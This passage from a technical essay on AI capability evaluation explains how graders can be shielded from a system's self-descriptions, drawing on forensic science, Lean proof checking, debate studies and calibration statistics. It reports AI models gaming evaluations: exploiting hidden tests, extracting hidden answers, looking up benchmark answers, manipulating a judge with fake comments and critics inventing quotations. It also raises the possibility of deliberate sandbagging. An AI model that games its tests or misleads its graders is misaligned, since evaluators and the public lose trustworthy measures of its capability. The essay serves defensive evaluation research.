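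For AI evaluations, the most important limitation is that participants made their overall assessment only after seeing everything, and no rule restricted how they used the late information. The experiment therefore tested only the order of information, and it suggests that order alone is not enough.

*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* also found that many participants judging deaths from a single gunshot wound changed the conclusions they drew from the autopsy to fit the circumstances of the death, whichever they saw first. This was not necessarily a mistake, because an autopsy may reveal little about whether such a death was a suicide. The study suggests that order matters least when the physical evidence is either very weak or very clear. If so, showing graders the system's self-report late will do little to help those who can't judge the end state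 without it.

There is still little evidence from real casework. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, more laboratories are adopting the method, but few have published accounts of how they do it.

### First impressions and control of the order

A recorded first judgement can itself cause bias. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and then tended to stick to it. The revision rule makes this worse, because it requires a reason to change a score but none to keep it. If graders often fail runs that look incomplete from the end state alone, the evaluation will underestimate what the system can do. Letting graders answer "impossible to tell yet" should reduce this problem, because they then have no guess to defend. They should still need a checkable fact to give a score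 later.

Whoever sets the order also gains influence over the result, and the three criteria leave room for disagreement. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about sexual abuse, given a video of the interview, a transcript and a statement from the suspect. The researchers interpreted the criteria as putting the video first, then the transcript, then the suspect's statement. Only 16 chose that order, and 24 put the transcript first. Some considered the video the most accurate record, but others feared the child's visible emotions would sway them.

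Withholding the wrong information can hide essential evidence. The pathologist who examined George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck, declined to watch the video of the incident before the autopsy, saying that this would avoid bias. In a letter to the editor, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point and that investigators should never hide them. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by delaying the grader's access to the log of faults in the test environment, so that the grader blames the system for a failure caused by a broken website.

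Evaluators can limit this influence by publishing the order before the first run and using it for every system they compare. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends treating what an LLM judge sees as part of the evaluation protocol, and notes that evaluators often do not report it.

### Fresh contexts and cost

When the judge is an LLM, each release needs a new conversation that contains only the material released so far. A language model can draw on everything in its prompt, so listing the end state first and telling the model to judge it before considering the closing message doesn't keep the message from influencing that judgement.

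Including the earlier scores in the new conversation can anchor the judge, as Kapetanovic and colleagues found with scores from supposed earlier attempts, but without them the judge can't tell what it is revising. One solution is to keep the scores outside the conversation. The judge receives the rubric and the material, and lists any checkable facts in the latest release that bear on an item. A second judge, in its own fresh conversation, checks each fact against the record without reading the system's argument for it. A program then applies the confirmed facts to the stored scores and writes the log. This design follows from the evidence on anchoring and deference, but it still needs testing.

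Sequential unmasking also costs more than the "virtually no cost" Krane and colleagues describe. Suppose a run has a rubric of 1,000 tokens, an end state of 2,000, actions and reasoning of 40,000 each, and a closing message of 1,000. A judge who sees everything at once reads 84,000 tokens. Using four fresh conversations, starting with the rubric and end state and then adding the actions, reasoning and closing message one at a time, takes 213,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many, before any fact-checking. Human graders don't have to reread everything, but they do have to stop and record their findings at each stage. An evaluator can save money by using the full sequence only when a program can't settle the result from the end state.

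One advantage of LLM judges is that an evaluator can start a new conversation and have the same model grade the run again with the material in a different order. This wouldn't work with a person who has already read the system's closing message, because they can't unread it.

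## Automatic checks and opposing arguments

Blinding and sequential unmasking control what a grader reads and when. An evaluator can also replace the grader with a program, which ignores anything the system says about its work, or keep the grader and have someone argue against the system.

### Grading by program

Hidden tests are the usual way to grade software. The evaluator prepares inputs with known correct outputs, keeps them from the system, and runs the finished program on them. A system that could see the tests might write a program that handles only those cases. But hiding the tests doesn't help if they are too easy. The model trained by Wen and colleagues learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed many harder ones.

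When an agent changes a database or website, a program can compare the end state with what the task required. The evaluator has to specify what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed. If a customer asks an agent to cancel one booking and it cancels three, a program that checks only the requested booking will record a success.

In mathematics, a program can check a proof. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

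### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone reading 10,000 lines a day more than four and a half years to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

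They started with the statement to be proved. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported file, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. The exported file was inert, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered with the checkers.

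*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also records that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because authors can add false axioms or tell Lean to skip a proof (Lean community, *Did you prove it?*).

Eloquence could not have affected the outcome, because every checker would have returned the same result whether Alpöge called the proof a triumph or admitted doubts about it. The result also did not depend on anyone understanding the proof, so a large gap in skill between the system and its human graders did no harm.

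### What the program leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and can't be proved. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous in an evaluation, because it can have a valid proof.

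The Lean community's guidelines also point out that an author can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to a statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Such a name is a self-description that can mislead anyone who doesn't read the definition beneath it.

Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but other statements are much harder to check. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. According to Xena, nobody was known to have claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones carefully. The post also covers 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that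 a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

The evaluator should write the formal statement before the run and have a specialist check it, so that the system supplies only the proof.

Software tests can also fail to check what a task requires. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models argue about solutions to problems from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The arguments exposed mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests, and the researchers used them to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

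A proof checker can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency, though a bug in the compiler that builds it could still cause an error. To reduce that risk, its developer, Joachim Breitner, used AI to translate it into another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. So far the danger from AI agents seems theoretical. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

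### When a system exploits the program

Most grading programs get far less scrutiny than Lean's kernel, and AI agents do exploit them. NIST describes agents that were supposed to repair software in SWE-bench Verified but searched the project's version history for information about later versions. Scale AI found that some models looked up benchmark answers online. Their performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

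GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Because of such cheating, METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on whether cheating counted as failure or success.

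It is unclear whether to count a cheating attempt as a failure or a success. The model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and produced an estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made the resulting estimate very uncertain.

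Someone also has to decide which attempts were cheating, which brings back the judgement that the program was supposed to remove. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. A reviewer applying this definition to a borderline case may read the model's explanation of what it did and be persuaded by it. Evaluators should shield this reviewer from such explanations as carefully as they would shield a grader. They should also publish the score under each way of counting these attempts, as METR did.

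### Opposing experts in court

Courts can't run an expert's opinion through a proof checker, so they rely on each side to expose the weaknesses in the other's case. Each side calls its own experts and cross-examines its opponent's. A court can also appoint an expert who works for neither side.

Opposing arguments can make a judge better at telling sound claims from unsound ones, or they can just make the judge more sceptical. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones. If an opponent's arguments reduce the acceptance rate for unsound claims to 25% without changing the rate for sound ones, the judge has become more discerning. If the rates fall to 70% for sound claims and 20% for unsound ones, the judge rejects more unsound claims but also more sound ones.

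The jury experiments described earlier show signs of both. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, jurors who heard cross-examination about the flawed rat study no longer favoured the scientist behind it, but they didn't favour the scientist with the sounder study either. Both scientists testified in every version, so the experiment doesn't show what an opposing expert adds. Cooper and Neuhaus found that jurors distrusted highly paid experts, which looks more like plain scepticism.

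### Debate before a weaker judge

AI researchers have tested a similar arrangement called debate. In the original 2018 proposal, two equally capable systems defend different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Its supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer unopposed.

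*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that results on debate were mixed by 2024. Debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An evaluation falls between these two cases because the grader has the whole transcript, but it may be so long that an opponent who points to the decisive step is effectively revealing hidden evidence.

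In 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with a single adviser on claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser improved GPT-4o's judgements when it argued for the correct answer, but made them much worse when it argued for the wrong one. Debate brought smaller gains but was safer, especially for a weaker judge. A grader who reads only the tested system's account also has a single adviser, and doesn't know whether it is arguing for the correct answer.

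Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Judges chose between two statements once before reading the debate and again afterwards.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
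| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for the human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The human judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. The published percentages imply that there were about 92 human judges, so their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but the human judges were still often wrong.

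Adding more human judges helped when they voted. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss their answers after the debate brought no further improvement. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion could even favour the wrong answer. In panels of three, a lone correct judge abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone mistaken judge adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the lone mistaken judge was the more likely to switch. An evaluator who wants several LLM judges should therefore use different models and have them vote separately.

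### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied a form of debate that fits capability evaluations better. One model solves a problem, and a second model, the critic, checks the solution and can agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge sees everything and decides whether the solution is right. They used programming problems and visual puzzles whose solutions a program could check.

The critic improved the judge's accuracy compared with consultancy in three of the five pairs of models tested. The gains were 14 to 16 points on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, although one of them halved when the judge had simpler instructions. In these pairs, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed roughly the same, so the judge had become better at telling correct solutions from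 incorrect ones, not just more likely to reject solutions. A second adviser on the solver's side did not produce the same benefit in the programming tests.

The critic made no difference for the other two pairs because it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking 82% of the time without a critic, but only 31% of the time with one. It summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it, much as the judges in the experiment by Brown and colleagues deferred to a supposed expert.

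This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests two checks that take little effort. Before using a critic, the evaluator can measure whether the critic classifies finished work more accurately than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. One round of criticism is probably enough, since further rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs where the critic helped.

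A suitable critic will be hardest to find for the newest systems. If the tested system is the most capable model available, the best critic may be another copy of it, which is likely to share many of its mistakes.

### A critic that wants to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers did this. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A critic can also mislead the judge.

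When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. The solver reached 77.3% when trained on verdicts from a program that checked the final answers, so a program was still the better grader where one existed.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. An evaluator should therefore treat a critic's text as cautiously as the tested system's, and require every objection to cite something the judge can check.

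In this experiment, arguing for the true verdict gave a critic no automatic advantage. A critic trained to classify solutions learned to do it accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, which is roughly the role of a court-appointed expert. But they still rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training, but rarely did by the end. A critic seems to need neutral incentives to stay neutral, so training it to be accurate is safer than training it to win and then telling it to be fair. Forensic experts in the study by Murrie and colleagues showed a similar bias, leaning towards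 whichever side they thought had hired them.

### Research proposals

There are no tests or agreed answers for some of the abilities that matter most for AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, published in August 2026, measures whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the proposals.

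The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that its score was not entirely due to luck.

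Some of the models' errors would be easy for a system to exploit. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Despite instructions not to, the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points.

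The human standard is uncertain too. Researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. This rose to 68% after discussion, when only strongly felt judgements were kept. Baig and colleagues may therefore be counting some reasonable disagreements as model mistakes.

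Debate is unlikely to fix such an evaluation for now. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it could tell good work from bad better than the judge could, and hardly any model can tell good from bad among these proposals. An evaluator who needs a score for this kind of work should use several human experts, have them judge separately before they discuss it, and publish how often they agreed.

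## Measuring whether a grader has been shielded

Any of these protections can fail. An editor can overlook a claim in a code comment, and a grader can check a claim, find it false and defer to it anyway. An evaluator therefore has to measure how much the system's words still affect the score. The most direct way is to change the words and grade the same run again.

### Pairs of transcripts

Each pair consists of two transcripts of the same run that differ only in how the system describes its own work. One might report success confidently and the other plainly. *Gaming the Judge* used this design for reasoning traces, and it works equally well for closing messages and notes.

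Both versions should go through the whole protocol, starting from the raw transcript, so that the test also covers the editor's work. If the two versions differ only in the closing message and the editor deletes closing messages, the grader receives identical files. The test then shows no effect, even if the system's claims usually reach the grader through its code comments. The evaluator should therefore vary the self-description wherever the system can write one.

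An LLM judge can grade each version of a run in a fresh conversation. A person would remember the run, so each human grader should see only one version. Assigning the versions at random keeps the strictest graders from getting all the plain ones.

Let dᵢ be the score of run i with the confident report minus its score with the plain report. The estimated persuasion effect over n pairs is the average difference, with a 95% confidence interval of about

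average of dᵢ ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If the grader only passes or fails runs, let b be the share that pass only with the confident report and c the share that pass only with the plain one. The estimate is then b − c, and

s² = b + c − (b − c)².

With b at 12% and c at 4%, the estimate is 8 percentage points, and 200 pairs give an interval from about 2.6 to 13.4 points. For an interval of ±h, the evaluator needs

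n = 1.96² × s² ÷ h²

pairs, or about 660 for ±3 points. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 2,090 runs in each of two groups if they passed 40% and 48% of the time, because the groups would also differ by chance in how well the runs went. These formulas treat runs as independent. If there are several runs of the same task, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks.

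To show that a grader is shielded, the evaluator should decide in advance the largest effect that would be harmless, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. An interval that includes zero is not enough, since a small test can easily produce one when the effect is large. Suppose random inconsistency flips 3% of verdicts in each direction. With 580 pairs the interval is ±2 points, so an estimate within one point of zero would rule out an effect of more than 3 points. Grading some unchanged transcripts twice shows how many flips come from inconsistency alone.

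Confident reports are also often longer, so an evaluator may want a third version with an uninformative message. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used such a placebo, showing LLM judges a coding agent's software changes alone, with the agent's own final message, or with a placebo message. On average, the agents' messages did not make the judges accept more failed changes. These were ordinary reports, not rewritten to persuade, and the judges could read the code, so the result is compatible with the large effects of invented progress. But it is a good reason to measure the effect instead of assuming it.

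### Telling strictness from discernment

A grader can ignore everything a system says about its work and still be inaccurate. Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message and signal completion with a database entry. GPT-4o scored at most 0.54 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing gives 0.5. A purpose-built detector scored 0.95 on the same data, so the evidence was in the records.

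Evaluators can test a grader's accuracy and its resistance to persuasion together by planting runs whose outcome they already know. The most informative are failures that the system reports confidently and successes that it reports modestly, because in both cases the report suggests the wrong outcome. The invented figures below show why a test needs both kinds.

| Grader | Confident failures passed | Modest successes passed | Difference |
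|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Warned about persuasion | 25% | 70% | 45 points |
| Well shielded | 15% | 85% | 70 points |

In a test with only planted failures, the warning would appear to improve the grader greatly, even though it had only made the grader stricter. Youden's index is recall minus the false positive rate.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how badly a one-sided test can mislead. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that handles every request correctly. A program changes one step of a correct run, for example by issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, then replays the run so the recorded results are all real. Each faulty run therefore has a matching correct run, and nobody has to label either.

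An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories. It could not have detected these faults, because they left the reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same text for each faulty run and its correct counterpart. With newer software running the model, the same judge flagged only 20% to 26% of these faults. Evaluators should therefore use the same software to grade both runs in a pair.

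When Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model read and check every step, it flagged all the faults in these four categories and none of the correct runs. It did much worse on the fault closest to a false self-description, an invented promise added to the reply. Of the four such sentences tested, it flagged one every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. A judge that checks a system's actions carefully may still not check the claims in its reply.

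The exact rates come from two small models in one simulated setting and probably won't hold elsewhere. Zero false alarms in 100 correct runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 correct runs without a false alarm.

### Planted cases in crime laboratories

Forensic laboratories also test their examiners on cases with known answers, but the examiners usually know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate their accuracy, partly because the packaging and paperwork don't resemble ordinary casework. When the US Centers for Disease Control compared open and blind tests in clinical laboratories, most laboratories scored perfectly on the open tests but at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. Critics of firearms accuracy studies also point out that the participating examiners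 are volunteers (Undark, 2026).

The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that the programme covers six sections and tests the laboratory's entire quality management system. Staff invent the details of a crime, submit the evidence in the name of a cooperating police officer, and send it through the police property room. Toxicology analysts spotted fewer than 5% of the first 317 mock cases, and their best clue was that the handwriting on the forms was neater than most officers'. The director gives analysts a $10 gift card for each mock case they identify, and staff use what the analysts noticed to make later cases more convincing.

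Between December 2015 and June 2021, the firearms examiners reached 570 conclusions in 51 mock cases without an unsatisfactory result. But they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Some of the evidence may have been too poor to support an answer, but an examiner can also avoid mistakes by declining to decide. Evaluators should therefore report how often a grader answers "impossible to tell yet", separately from its errors.

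Planted runs in an AI evaluation also need to look real. A report in another model's style could give one away, much as neat handwriting did in Houston. An evaluator can ask graders to mark any run they think is planted, then check whether they mark planted runs more often than real ones.

Mock cases can also contaminate real results. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) recorded that the Houston laboratory had accidentally uploaded two mock DNA profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database. An evaluator has to remove the planted runs before calculating a system's score.

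*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument. Failing such a check invalidates any claim of accuracy, although an instrument that passes may still measure inaccurately in the field.

### How grader error changes a score

Let p be a system's true success rate, q the rate the grader reports, and FPR the grader's false positive rate. The formula given earlier for how often people approve a model's answers applies to any grader:

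q = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR.

Suppose a system succeeds in 30% of its runs and the grader's recall is 0.90. With an FPR of 0.10,

q = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34.

If persuasive reports raise the FPR to 0.35,

q = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.515.

The measured success rate has risen by half although the system is no more capable.

Solving the first equation for p gives the standard correction:

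p = (q − FPR) ÷ (recall − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The evaluator estimates recall and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs, which is called calibration. In the example, using the correct FPR gives the true rate: (0.515 − 0.35) ÷ (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.30.

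But suppose the evaluator calibrated the grader on an earlier model that reported its work plainly, and still uses an FPR of 0.10. The correction then gives

(0.515 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) ≈ 0.52,

while the true value is still 0.30. The corrected figure is even slightly worse than the raw one. If the earlier model also succeeded in 30% of its runs, the raw scores would put the two equally able models 17.5 points apart, and the corrected scores would put them almost 22 points apart. The correction divides any difference between the raw scores by recall − FPR, so it also magnifies a difference that persuasion created.

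The correction assumes that the grader treats successes and failures in the evaluation the same way it treated them during calibration. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. A more persuasive system breaks the assumption even when the judge and prompt stay the same, so calibration on one model's transcripts does not carry over to another's.

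Recalibration fixes this error, but persuasion still makes the result less precise. Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from a variance of about

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × recall(1 − recall)/m₁] ÷ (recall − FPR)²,

where n is the number of graded runs, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. With 500 graded runs and 100 labels of each kind, the estimate in the example is accurate to about ±8 points when the FPR is 0.10, and to about ±15 points when it is 0.35. Accurate human graders who marked 200 randomly chosen runs would get within about 6 points without an LLM judge. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough to beat purely human evaluation with the same number of labels.

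### Calibration on real systems

Li compared the verdicts of three LLM judges with the results of software tests on 35 public submissions by coding agents. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed changes. Using the judges' error rates on the previous version to correct a new version's score raised the error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction magnifies.

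The judges in this comparison saw only the changes to the code, so what the agents said about their work cannot have caused the difference. Stronger agents probably make mistakes that look more plausible. Evaluators therefore have to recalibrate a grader for each new model, even if they withhold everything the model says about its work.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which correcting for judge error made a wrong comparison much worse. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

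Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge could barely tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. Fiedler then used a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them. It correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but overstated the lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when those rates differ.

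### One model for scores and graders

An evaluation with several systems, graders and kinds of report would need many separate corrections. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes estimating all the influences on a score together with Bayesian generalised linear models, which add up the influences and convert the total into the probability of each possible mark. Because the models are Bayesian, they give a range of plausible values for each influence and how probable each value is, which is useful when there is little data.

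The simplest model in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) has one term for the grader and another for the system, so it estimates which system is better while allowing for a strict grader. Adding a term for each combination of grader and system shows whether an LLM grader favours its own model family. In a hierarchical version, each grader's strictness comes from a distribution for its type, human or LLM, which gives steadier estimates for graders who have marked only a few runs.

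Dubois and colleagues also include a term for length, whose strength can vary from one grader to another. An evaluator could add self-description in the same way. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the model would be

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + system + run + s × D,

where D is 1 for the confident report and 0 for the plain one, and s is the persuasion effect for that grader. If the chance of a pass is x, the log-odds are the logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x). Raising the FPR from 10% to 35% corresponds to an s of about 1.58. The same s takes a run from a 50% chance of passing to 83%, but from 1% to only 5%, so it matters most when the grader is unsure.

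To test a protocol, the evaluator grades some runs with it and some without, then adds two terms. One accounts for any change the protocol makes to the grader's strictness, and the other, t × D, applies only to shielded grading. The persuasion effect remaining under the protocol is s + t. With planted cases, the evaluator can estimate these terms separately for successes and failures, and so determine whether the grader has become better at distinguishing the two or just stricter.

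The evaluator has to set D by rewriting reports, as in the paired test, because a system that sounds confident may also have done better work.

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating an effect as negligible if its whole plausible range lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on the log-odds scale. An s of 0.18 raises a 50% chance of passing to 54.5%, which may be too much when a release decision depends on a narrow margin. All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real graders. Nobody seems to have fitted a model with a self-description term to a real evaluation.

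### When the reference labels are wrong

The hardest problem is that the people who supply the labels may also be swayed. Lee and colleagues define a correct answer as one that people judge to be correct, and Dubois and colleagues treat human scores as a form of ground truth. Neither method can detect an error that the human graders share with the LLM judge.

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 runs succeed and the judge passes 515. Suppose the human graders recognise all 300 successes, but confident reports persuade them to accept 140 of the 700 failures as well, and the judge also passes those 140. Measured against the human labels, the judge has an FPR of 19%, although the true figure is 35%. The correction then returns a success rate of 44%, the same rate at which the human graders passed runs. This estimate is 14 points too high, even though the judge is well calibrated to the human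 labels.

The paired test avoids this problem because it compares two verdicts on the same work and needs no labels. Measuring accuracy does require labels, and the safest ones come from a program or from planted cases like Mohammadi's. Even these are imperfect, and Li treats software tests as a reference standard rather than the truth because the tests can be wrong.

If only people can label the work, they should have plenty of time and should not see the system's description of itself. This will not always be enough, since Wen and colleagues found that a model's code could mislead people even without an argument alongside it. The evaluator can check the labellers with a few planted cases.

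Planted persuasion may also be weaker than what the tested system would write itself. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the misleading reasoning in *Gaming the Judge*. The paper acknowledges that other models' rewrites might work better or worse and that agents could discover new strategies. A grader that resists an older model's reports may still be persuaded by a frontier model's.

One remedy is to have the tested system write the confident reports on its own failed runs. But a system that recognises the purpose of the test could deliberately write unconvincing ones. The evaluator could also have several models of increasing ability write reports on the same failed runs. If reports by more capable models sway the grader more, the evaluator should expect a still stronger model to sway it even more.

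## A complete protocol for one evaluation, and where it fails

An invented example, with illustrative figures, shows how these protections fit together. A developer asks an outside evaluator to test whether its new model can complete fifty software tasks that would each take a skilled engineer one to five days. Under the developer's policy, the model needs stronger safeguards before release if it succeeds in at least half of its runs, so the dangerous error is a score that is too low.

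### Before the first run

The evaluator has a private pool of 80 tasks. It draws 50 at random for the final test and uses the other 30 to work out prompts and settings. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives a reason for a private, random draw. In its mathematical model, a developer who knows the test tasks has no incentive to train for anything else, while one who has to guess does better by improving the system broadly. This benefit shrinks as the developer sees more tasks over repeated evaluations, so the evaluator should keep adding new kinds of task.

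The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and reporting results only on the other 20–30%. With 50 final tasks, that would take a pool of about 200. Long tasks are expensive to write, so 30 tuning tasks is a reasonable compromise.

Before getting access to the model, the evaluator sets the rubrics, the computing budget, the number of runs (four per task), the editing rules, the release order and how cheating will be handled. It also decides how large a persuasion effect it would consider harmless. The network calls this preregistration and counts drafting the results report in advance as part of it.

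### Who grades what

An operator runs the model, an editor prepares the grading files, and the graders have no contact with the model or the operator. A separate reviewer reads the full transcripts for cheating.

| Tasks | Runs | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | Port a library to another programming language | Hidden tests |
| 12 | 48 | Move a payment service to a new database, with a script that can undo the move | Hidden tests, then two LLM judges for requirements the tests don't cover |
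| 8 | 32 | Find out why a large system is slow and propose a redesign | Software engineers |

The two LLM judges and the tested model come from three different model families. Engineers also mark 24 of the 48 runs in the second group so the evaluator can estimate the judges' errors. In the third group, a second engineer independently marks half of the runs.

The evaluator mixes 16 planted cases into the engineers' work, half of them failures with confident reports and half successes with modest ones. The evaluator also tests the LLM judges with pairs of altered reports. If 3% of verdicts flipped at random in each direction, the 48 runs alone would measure the persuasion effect only to within about 7 percentage points, so the evaluator adds runs from the tuning tasks.

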